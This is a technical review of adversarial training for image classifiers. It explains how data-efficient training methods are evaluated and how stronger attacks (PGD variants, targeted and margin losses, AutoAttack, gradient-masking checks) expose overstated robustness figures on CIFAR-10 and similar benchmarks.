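# Testing whether data-efficient adversarial training stays robust against strong multi-step attacks

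## Background: adversarial training and ways to do it with less data

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to classify images correctly even when someone has altered them to fool it. During training, an algorithm attacks the training images, and the classifier learns from the attacked versions. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, counted the method among the few defences that had withstood attacks that broke many others. It often takes several times as long as ordinary training, so a number of researchers have tried to speed it up by using the training data more sparingly. Many of them report that the resulting classifier is about as robust as one from full adversarial training, which attacks every training example. Whether they are right depends on how strongly they attacked the finished classifier and what they compared it with.

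### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write it as $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the perturbation, and they count only images that the classifier got right before the change. The limit is called the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Most work measures the perturbation with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker can alter every pixel as long as $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps between black and full intensity, which a person would struggle to see.

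Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack at a named budget. Both differ from a third quantity, the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that stay correct under every perturbation the budget allows. For $M$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and a classifier that outputs the label $\hat y(\cdot)$,

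$$R_{\text{true}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big],\qquad R_{\text{attack}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big],$$

where $\delta_i$ is the one perturbation that the attack came up with for image $i$. Papers report the right-hand number. Their readers want the left-hand one.

### Training as a min-max problem

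Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation that produces the highest loss. Training then chooses weights that make this highest loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimisation. If training could bring the inner maximum close to zero on every image, no allowed perturbation would fool the network.

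Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack, called the training attack. The loss this attack finds is at most the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. When the training attack misses the worst perturbation, the network is not trained on it directly.

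Two variants of this objective appear often in work on data efficiency. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, rests on splitting the robust error in two: the natural error (images the classifier gets wrong anyway) and the boundary error (images it gets right but which lie too close to a decision boundary). The loss has a term for each:

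$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the inner attack here looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, without using the label. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) gives $\beta=6$ and ten attack steps as the usual settings for CIFAR-10. *Less is More* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) says that MART, the other variant, also combines a natural-error term with a robustness term. Because each objective balances clean and robust accuracy differently, the fair comparison for a data-efficient method that uses TRADES is full TRADES.

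### FGSM and PGD step by step

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the whole budget in that direction:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

A single-step attack computes the perturbation from one gradient at the original image. This works well only if the loss is close to linear across the whole box of allowed perturbations.

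Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image.
3. Move each pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: if a pixel's total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from the second step until $k$ steps are done.

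In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y))\big).$$

PGD-20 means twenty steps. PGD-50-10 means fifty steps with ten random restarts, where an image counts as robust only if all ten runs fail.

A two-pixel image can illustrate one update. Let the pixels be (120, 200) on the 0–255 scale, with $\varepsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$, the values Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Suppose the random start is $\delta=(7,-3)$, so the attack begins at (127, 197), and the gradient there is (0.40, −0.05). The step uses only the gradient's sign, (+1, −1), so both pixels move by 2, although the loss is eight times less sensitive to the second. This gives $\delta=(9,-5)$. The first entry exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the projection reduces it to 8, leaving $\delta=(8,-5)$ and the image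 (128, 195).

If the gradient at this new point is (0.20, 0.10), the second sign has flipped, and the next update gives (10, −3), which the projection turns into (8, −3). PGD has reversed direction on the second pixel, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step. If FGSM's gradient at (120, 200) had the signs (+1, −1), it would move straight to (128, 192) and stop.

The same example shows how PGD can get stuck. If the gradient at $(8,-3)$ has the signs (+1, −1) again, the attack returns to $(8,-5)$, then to $(8,-3)$, and keeps alternating between these two points. Doldo and colleagues frequently observed such cycles on images where PGD failed, and they save time by stopping the attack as soon as it revisits a point.

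### What the attack costs, and what fewer attacks save

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. Training with a $k$-step attack needs $k$ pairs of passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights, so it takes roughly $k+1$ times as much computation. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with seven PGD steps, which is 6.9 times as long, compared with the estimate of 8.

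One way to reduce the computation is to weaken the attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) note in *Fast is better than free* that training with FGSM takes only twice as much computation as standard training. However, single-step training is liable to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls towards zero. The alternative is to keep the multi-step attack and run it on fewer images. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021) argue for this approach in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, partly because it works with any training attack and any objective, including TRADES, whereas FGSM is tied to the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

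The time saved by using less data depends on what the method does with the images it doesn't attack. If it discards them and trains on a fraction $q$ of the data, an epoch takes $q$ times as long as a full one, plus the time to select the images. Reselecting every $T$ epochs by attacking the whole training set adds about $1/T$ of a full epoch's time to each epoch. With $q=0.3$ and $T=20$, an epoch takes about 0.35 times as long as a full one, a speed-up of 2.9. With the same settings, Li and colleagues report speed-ups of 3.01 and 3.45 for two selection rules, using TRADES on CIFAR-10.

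If a method also trains on the clean versions of the images it doesn't attack, each of those images still requires one pair of passes. Attacking a share $p$ of the images then needs $(pk+1)/(k+1)$ of the passes used in full adversarial training. For ten steps and $p=0.2$ that is 3/11, a saving of 73 per cent in theory. Measured times can differ from this estimate. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, timed full training on CIFAR-10 at 18.7 minutes and their own method, which attacks 20 per cent of each batch, at 16.1. A rival selection rule that they reran at the same 20 per cent took 99.9 minutes, more than five times as long as full training. Scoring the images can cancel the whole saving, at least in a given implementation, so counting the attacks avoided is not enough to show that a method is faster.

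### Three families of data-efficient training

Data-efficient methods differ in what they do to the individual terms of the min-max objective. Give each training image $i$ its own weight $w_i$ and its own budget $\varepsilon_i$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_i}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

Full adversarial training sets every $w_i$ to 1 and every $\varepsilon_i$ to $\varepsilon$.

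**Dropping examples** sets $w_i=0$ for part of the data. Some authors call this pruning; others speak of a coreset, a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole. Dolatabadi and colleagues look for a subset $S$ of the full set $V$, with weights $\gamma_j$, whose summed gradient comes close to that of all the data:

$$\min_{S\subseteq V,\ \gamma}\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta\Phi_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta\Phi_j\Big\|,$$

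where $\Phi_i$ is the adversarial loss on image $i$. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so they use greedy approximations, and they choose afresh every few epochs as the weights change. Li and colleagues adapt the same gradient-matching idea and add a rule that picks the subset after which the network does best on attacked validation images. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) selects by hardness instead and favours easy examples, on the argument that they lead to a smoother decision boundary.

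The network does not train on a dropped image, in clean or attacked form, until a later selection includes it again. The gradients are also matched only for the weights at the time of selection, so the match becomes outdated as training continues. The resulting error is not guaranteed to be harmless in the directions that a strong attack later searches.

**Attacking only part of the data** keeps every $w_i$ above zero but sets $\varepsilon_i=0$ for images it does not attack. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack a subset of each batch and train on the rest clean. One of their rules picks images near the decision boundary, meaning those with a small logit margin. (A logit is a class score before conversion to a probability, and the margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.) Another picks images whose gradients point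 the same way as the batch's. They claim this reduces adversarial computation by up to 50 per cent.

Here the network trains on all the images, so it loses little information about what the classes look like. But it isn't penalized for adversarial examples close to the unattacked images, so robustness there has to carry over from the images that were attacked. Asante and colleagues give a simple reason why a large margin at an unattacked image is no substitute for this penalty. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit of the true class is $A-nt$ at distance $t$ from the image in some direction, while the other logit is zero. The margin at the image is $A$, but the label flips at distance $A/n$. However large $A$ is, a steep enough slope $n$ makes this distance arbitrarily small. With $A=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the classifier is very confident at the image but fails at a distance of 0.01.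 This proves that such classifiers exist, but how often training produces one is an empirical question.

**Weighting examples unequally** means attacking every image but letting $w_i$ vary, usually so that images near the boundary count more. The aim is to get more robustness from the same data. On its own this saves no computation, since every image still needs its attack. Images with low weights also have little influence on training, so the network adjusts little to classify their attacked versions correctly. Weighting can be combined with using less data, as when Dolatabadi and colleagues drop most of the data and then weight what remains by $\gamma_j$.

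### What a failed attack proves

To show that a classifier is not robust at an image, one perturbation that fools it is enough. To show that it is robust, somebody would have to rule out every perturbation within the budget, and an attack tries only a few of them. When it fails, there may be no adversarial example, or there may be one that the search did not reach. Scoring the image as robust in both cases can only err upwards, so

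$$R_{\text{true}}\le R_{\text{attack}}.$$

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255. It scored 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under PGD-7 (the same kind of attack it had trained on) and 45.8 per cent under PGD-20.

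True robust accuracy may be lower than the last figure, but Mądry and colleagues had reason to expect a small gap. They restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. Their evidence comes from networks trained normally or with full adversarial training, so it may not extend to a network trained on a fifth of the attacks.

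Tjeng and colleagues compared the upper bound that PGD gives on robust accuracy with the true value, which they could compute because their networks were small enough for an exact search. For a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 on a 0–1 scale was 60.8 per cent when measured with PGD, but the true value was 51.0 per cent. For a network of the same architecture at a budget of 0.1, the gap was only 0.3 points. Both networks were trained for provable robustness rather than against PGD, but a small adversarially trained network also had a gap, of 0.7 points at the 0.1 budget. PGD failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

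More steps make an attack stronger, but only up to a point. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but found that some images withstand thousands of steps. Once PGD has entered a cycle, further steps from that starting point are useless, though another starting point or loss function might still succeed. *Gradient masking*, a state in which the gradients mislead the attack, can make it fail from every starting point. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by building a copy of the defence that is as similar as possible, planting an adversarial example in it, and checking whether the attack finds it. If the attack misses the planted example, it is too weak to support a claim about the original defence.

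Certification approaches the truth from below. A certificate is a proof, for one image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and the share of test images that are both correct and certified is a floor that, as *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses, no adversary within the budget can break through. Together the two methods bracket the true value:

$$R_{\text{certified}}\le R_{\text{true}}\le R_{\text{attack}}.$$

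The gap between the certified lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound found by attacking the network can be wide. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both for a CIFAR-10 network designed for certification, with perturbations limited to an $\ell_2$ norm (Euclidean length) of 108/255. The certified accuracy is 40.4 per cent, and the accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run together, is 62.6 per cent. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. Adversarially trained networks usually have no certified lower bound. Doldo and colleagues describe adversarial training as a defence with no provable bounds to rely on, so a claim that such a network is robust depends entirely on the strength of the attack used to test it.

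### Two questions about a data-efficient model

Testing whether a model withstands attacks stronger than the one it trained on requires no comparison with other models. If robust accuracy holds roughly steady as the evaluation attack uses more steps, more restarts and different loss functions, the model has probably learned something more general than resistance to its training attack. If robust accuracy collapses, the earlier score overstated the model's robustness.

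Does the model lose more than full training does? Some loss is normal. The network of Mądry and colleagues attacked every training image and still fell by 4.2 points between PGD-7 and PGD-20, so a fall of four points in a data-efficient model would be no evidence against its selection rule. Write $F$ for the robust accuracy of the fully trained model and $D$ for that of the data-efficient one, each under a weak and a strong attack. Then

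$$F_{\text{strong}}-D_{\text{strong}}=(F_{\text{weak}}-D_{\text{weak}})+\big[(D_{\text{weak}}-D_{\text{strong}})-(F_{\text{weak}}-F_{\text{strong}})\big].$$

The bracket on the right is the extra loss, which can't be calculated from a paper that reports only a weak attack. Suppose full training scores 50 per cent under the weak attack and 46 per cent under the strong one. A data-efficient model that scores 48 and 38 per cent is two points behind under the weak attack but eight points behind under the strong one. A model that scores 44 and 40 per cent is six points behind under both, so the weak attack alone would have measured the difference accurately.

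Even under a strong attack, a model's measured accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so the difference between two models' measured accuracies does not bound the difference in their true robustness. An attack's strength depends on the defence it faces, so the same attack may give an accurate estimate for one model and a much too high one for the other. A fair comparison requires running the same attack on both models, and the attack must also work about equally well on each.

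## What makes one attack stronger than another

An attack on a trained classifier searches the perturbations that the budget allows. One attack is stronger than another if, at the same budget, it finds adversarial examples for more of the images that have them. To strengthen an attack, a tester can run more steps, choose a better step size, start from more points, target particular wrong classes, maximise a different loss function, or use a search method that doesn't need gradients. Adding computation to the same search soon stops helping, but changing the loss function can reveal adversarial examples that the old search missed for several per cent of the test images.

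### More steps

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) attacked several ResNet-18 networks (mid-sized image classifiers) on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. The table gives the robust accuracy of three of these networks, in per cent. They designed both the guided attack, which uses a different loss function from PGD, and GAT, a training method that makes its training examples with a single guided step.

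| Training method | PGD-7 | PGD-20 | PGD-500 | Guided attack, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | 50.38 | 47.35 | 46.96 | 44.94 | 44.57 |
| Full TRADES | 54.43 | 52.39 | 52.16 | 48.95 | 48.75 |
| GAT | 54.99 | 53.13 | 53.08 | 47.76 | 47.30 |

On the network from full adversarial training, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 500 took 25 times the computation and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. The guided attack lowered it by another 2.0 points with a fifth as many steps, so at least two images in every hundred had adversarial examples that 500 steps of PGD had missed. On GAT, the extra 480 steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by another 5.8.

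The loss curve flattens because PGD only moves uphill, so it ends at a local maximum or in a cycle around one, even when another part of the allowed box contains an adversarial example. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked a small network trained on pictures of clothing, saw the loss level off before 20 steps, and took this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. They were enough for that loss function and starting point, but a plateau can't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere in the box.

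In the table, GAT is 0.9 points ahead of TRADES under PGD-500 but 1.5 points behind under AutoAttack. Someone who ran PGD for 500 steps on both networks would still have picked the less robust one, because PGD missed more adversarial examples on GAT than on TRADES.

### Step size

In the two-pixel example above, PGD alternated between −5 and −3 on the second pixel because its step size was 2. A step of 1 would have taken it to −4, closer to the maximum between those two points. But with very small steps, the attack climbs the nearest slope and explores little of the box.

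No fixed step size suits every network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, and the runs tended to level off below the best loss at every size. They also tried step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$ on 43 published models. A step size of $\varepsilon/4$ was best on average, but the best choice varied between models, and $2\varepsilon$ worked best on a few. They suspect that the gradients of those few models were so unhelpful that something close to a random search worked better than following the gradients in smaller steps.

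Tuning an attack can strengthen it without adding gradient computations. The public leaderboard for a TRADES network listed 56.53 per cent robust accuracy under 1,000 plain sign-gradient steps. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues lowered this to 54.05 per cent by tuning the step size, the loss and the rule for turning gradients into steps, and by spreading the same 1,000 gradient computations over 20 starts of 50 steps each.

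### Restarts and targeted search

A restart gives the attack another chance to begin on the right slope. If a random start leads to an adversarial example with probability $p$, then $r$ independent starts find one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. At the left end of the allowed interval, class 2 scores higher than the true class. At the right end, class 1 comes close to the true class but stays below it. The loss rises towards both ends, so an attack that starts in the right half climbs to the right end and stops there without changing the prediction. If $p$ is the chance that a single random start succeeds, then with $p=0.5$, at least one of two starts succeeds 75 per cent of the time. In a more lopsided version, two starts succeed only 25 per cent of the time, so $p$ is about 0.13. If $p$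 were 0.001, an attack with 100 restarts would still miss the adversarial example about 90 per cent of the time.

Real networks seem to have images of this last kind. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, tuned PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts reduced accuracy to 45.18 per cent. With 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, which takes 900 times the computation, it reduced accuracy to 44.51 per cent.

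A targeted attack depends less on where it starts. For each wrong class $t$ in turn, it maximises $z_t-z_y$, where $z_t$ is the logit of the target class and $z_y$ that of the true class. In the one-input example, an attack aimed at class 2 climbs to the left from every starting point. Gowal and colleagues prove that when the network is linear within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, their targeted attack reduced accuracy to 44.05 per cent with the same amount of computation as the 180 restarts.

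The advantage depends on the network being nearly linear around each image, as the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were. On a handwritten-digit network that was not nearly linear, plain PGD with many restarts did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21 per cent against 88.43. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted ones and found the targeted runs stronger on 35 of 36 models for colour images. The gain was usually one to five points, but it reached 12.5 on one model.

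### The loss function

The attacker wants a wrong label. Cross-entropy is only a stand-in for that aim, and other stand-ins are possible. The margin loss,

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i,$$

is positive exactly when some wrong class has overtaken the true one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried both losses on a ResNet-18 trained with MART. One run of PGD-20 with cross-entropy left 55.41 per cent correct. Five restarts brought this down to 55.06, whereas a single run with the margin loss brought it down to 51.50.

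In the same paper, the order of MART and TRADES also reverses between attacks. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, MART is more accurate under cross-entropy PGD-20 (57.11 per cent to 55.23), but TRADES is more accurate under AutoAttack (50.06 per cent to 48.71). This is another reason to compare a data-efficient method with the full version of the same objective.

Researchers have built several losses to make the search more reliable. The guided attack of Sriramanan and colleagues adds a temporary term to the margin loss, computed on probabilities $f$ instead of logits:

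$$L=-f_y(\tilde x)+\max_{j\neq y}f_j(\tilde x)+\lambda\,\|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde x$ the attacked one. The extra term is large when the network's output has moved far from its output on the clean image. It smooths the loss early in the search and strengthens the pull towards classes whose probability has already changed a lot. The attack lowers $\lambda$ to zero as it goes, so by the end it is maximising the margin alone.

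Xu and colleagues replace each logit with the cosine of the angle between the network's last layer of features and the weights for that class. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change these angles, so the attack is scale-invariant. A network from full adversarial training classified 54.65 per cent of examples correctly under this version of PGD, compared with 56.64 per cent with cross-entropy and 54.95 per cent with the margin loss, so most of the gain came from dropping cross-entropy.

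Their attack did worse on networks that they had trained with the same cosine term. It left a TRADES network of this kind with 54.77 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 53.56 under the ordinary margin loss and 50.60 under AutoAttack. Adding the term to TRADES had raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points when measured with cross-entropy PGD, but by only 0.5 points when measured with AutoAttack. An attack can evidently be weak against a network whose training used a similar loss, so evaluating a defence with the attack it trained on can overstate its robustness.

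*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most dependable single loss on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. Attacks that switched between losses within one run were always stronger than the corresponding single-loss attacks.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. With two classes and a logit margin $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is

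$$\nabla_xL=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_xm.$$

The gradient's direction comes from $\nabla_xm$, and the fraction in front only sets its size. The fraction falls from about 0.27 at $m=1$ to 0.000045 at $m=10$. This shrinkage doesn't weaken PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign.

At $m=110$ the fraction is about $1.7\times10^{-48}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it runs. With the 16-bit numbers that Wong and colleagues used to speed up training, the fraction already rounds to zero at a margin of about 17.

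A network can reach such margins without being any more robust. Multiplying every logit by 110 turns a margin of 1 into 110 and leaves every decision unchanged. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose logits had become inflated without deliberate rescaling. Its clean accuracy was 81.30 per cent. Their cross-entropy attack reduced this only to 79.67 per cent, but a targeted attack with a loss unaffected by logit scale reduced it to 41.16 per cent. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD made the attack effective again. Rescaling the logits also showed that GAIRAT, a method that weights training images unequally, was less robust than it had appeared.

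Ordinary training on clean images keeps increasing the margin $m$, because the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ always falls as $m$ grows. Logit size is therefore worth checking in any method that leaves most of its training images unattacked.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Rounding to zero is one form of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

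"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three causes of gradient masking. Some defences include an operation that is numerically unstable or has no usable derivative. Others add randomness, so a single gradient is a poor estimate of the average one. Still others run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for an operation with no usable derivative when computing the gradient, and can counter randomness by averaging many gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences examined in the paper that did not depend on masking.

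Athalye and colleagues list five signs that something is wrong with the gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
- An attack that never sees the gradients beats one that does, although the second has more information.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack still fails on some images. An attacker who may change an image completely should always succeed.
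- Random sampling inside the budget turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

Any of these is a reason to distrust a robustness figure, but their absence is weaker evidence that the figure is sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises the habit of treating the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise.

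Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, deliberately produced masking with techniques that look harmless. They trained a network on single-step adversarial examples, with a large random start and heavy label smoothing. (Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the true class, here from 100 to 25 per cent, and spreads the rest over the other classes.) On CIFAR-10 the network kept 74.5 per cent robust accuracy under PGD-20, far above what full adversarial training achieves. Their own attack, which takes its directions partly from a second network without masking, reduced this to 34.7 per cent after 20 steps and 29.7 per cent after 50. They add that published defences which use label smoothing generally pass the five checks despite being masked.

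Replacing the single-step training attack with a ten-step one removed most of the masking. This is mildly reassuring for data-efficient methods that keep a multi-step attack, but the ten-step training attacked every image, so the result doesn't show what happens when most images go unattacked.

### The parts of AutoAttack

By 2020 the results of an evaluation depended heavily on how well the attack was tuned, and researchers testing their own defence had little incentive to tune it well. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune the attack themselves. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of an adaptive PGD called APGD, and two attacks not based on PGD.

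APGD begins with a step of twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the whole box of allowed perturbations. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the previous check left the step size unchanged. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The attack therefore searches widely at first and then refines its best candidate. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss.

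One run of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. Suppose the logits are 12, 9, 4 and 1, with the true class first. Then DLR is $(9-12)/(12-4)=-0.375$. Multiply all four logits by 100 and it is $-300/800$, which is still −0.375. The fraction in front of the cross-entropy gradient, meanwhile, goes from about 0.05 to a number that the computer rounds to zero. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change DLR either, because both differences stay the same.

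AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, with nine target classes:

$$\text{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}.$$

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class. This targeted attack had the least serious failures of the four. On every model it came within 12 points of the best attack, while the cross-entropy version was 89 points worse than the best on one model.

The third attack, FAB, comes from Croce and Hein's earlier paper *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than maximising a loss inside the budget, and succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget. It estimates the distance to a class boundary by dividing the difference between two logits by the size of that difference's gradient. Rescaling the logits multiplies the difference and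 its gradient by the same factor, so the estimate doesn't change.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square, queries the network for its scores, and keeps the change if the loss improves. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 such queries per image. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on adversarially trained colour-image models, but it works where gradients are useless. One defence in Croce and Hein's collection made the classifier's output discontinuous. FAB found no adversarial examples against it. The stronger APGD run reduced accuracy to 32.34 per cent, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44 per cent.

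### Counting the worst case on each image

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack, because attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images.

In an invented test set of 1,000 images, attack A leaves 462 classified correctly and attack B leaves 458, so either attack alone gives an estimated robust accuracy of about 46 per cent. Of the 1,000 images, 430 survive both attacks, 32 survive only A, 28 survive only B, and 510 survive neither. Only the 430 have no known adversarial example, so the robust accuracy to report is 43 per cent. Reporting the average of the two scores, or the lower one, would overstate it by about three points.

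On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's collection, the strongest single attack left 31.19 per cent of images correctly classified, and the four attacks together left 29.35 per cent. Adding restarts, different step sizes or any other attack can likewise only lower the figure, and each drop is backed by a concrete adversarial example.

### AutoAttack's effect on published figures

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. In 48 cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 points in 13 of those cases and 30 points in eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which was obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

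Plain adversarial training held up much better than most of its rivals. Mądry and colleagues' model fell from a reported 47.04 per cent to 44.04, Wong and colleagues' single-step model from 46.06 to 43.21, and Shafahi and colleagues' model from 46.19 to 41.47. Feature scattering, one of the label-smoothed defences that Naseer and colleagues studied, fell from 60.6 to 36.64. It had looked far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' model before the test, but ranked below that model afterwards.

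These figures are out of date, but AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions earlier criticisms that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability doesn't matter when the claim covers every perturbation within the budget. Resolution matters more when comparing results across datasets than when comparing two models on the same dataset.

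The full set of attacks takes a lot of computation. To see which parts are needed, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) switched them on one after another in *Less is More? An Ablation Study on AutoAttack for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. On a large adversarially trained network, APGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6 per cent of the images, and adding targeted APGD raised this to 32.2 per cent. Adding FAB and Square did not raise the success rate further, but it increased the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. The results were nearly the same for two other adversarially trained models.

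The fourth model used the discontinuous defence on which Square had done so well in 2020. The two APGD attacks succeeded on 75.6 per cent of the images, FAB again added nothing, and Square raised the total to 86.5 per cent. Melis and colleagues recommend running the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models and saving the full set of attacks for models suspected of gradient masking. That makes sense for a well-understood training method, but nobody yet knows whether a new data-efficient method produces reliable gradients, and running Square is a direct way to check.

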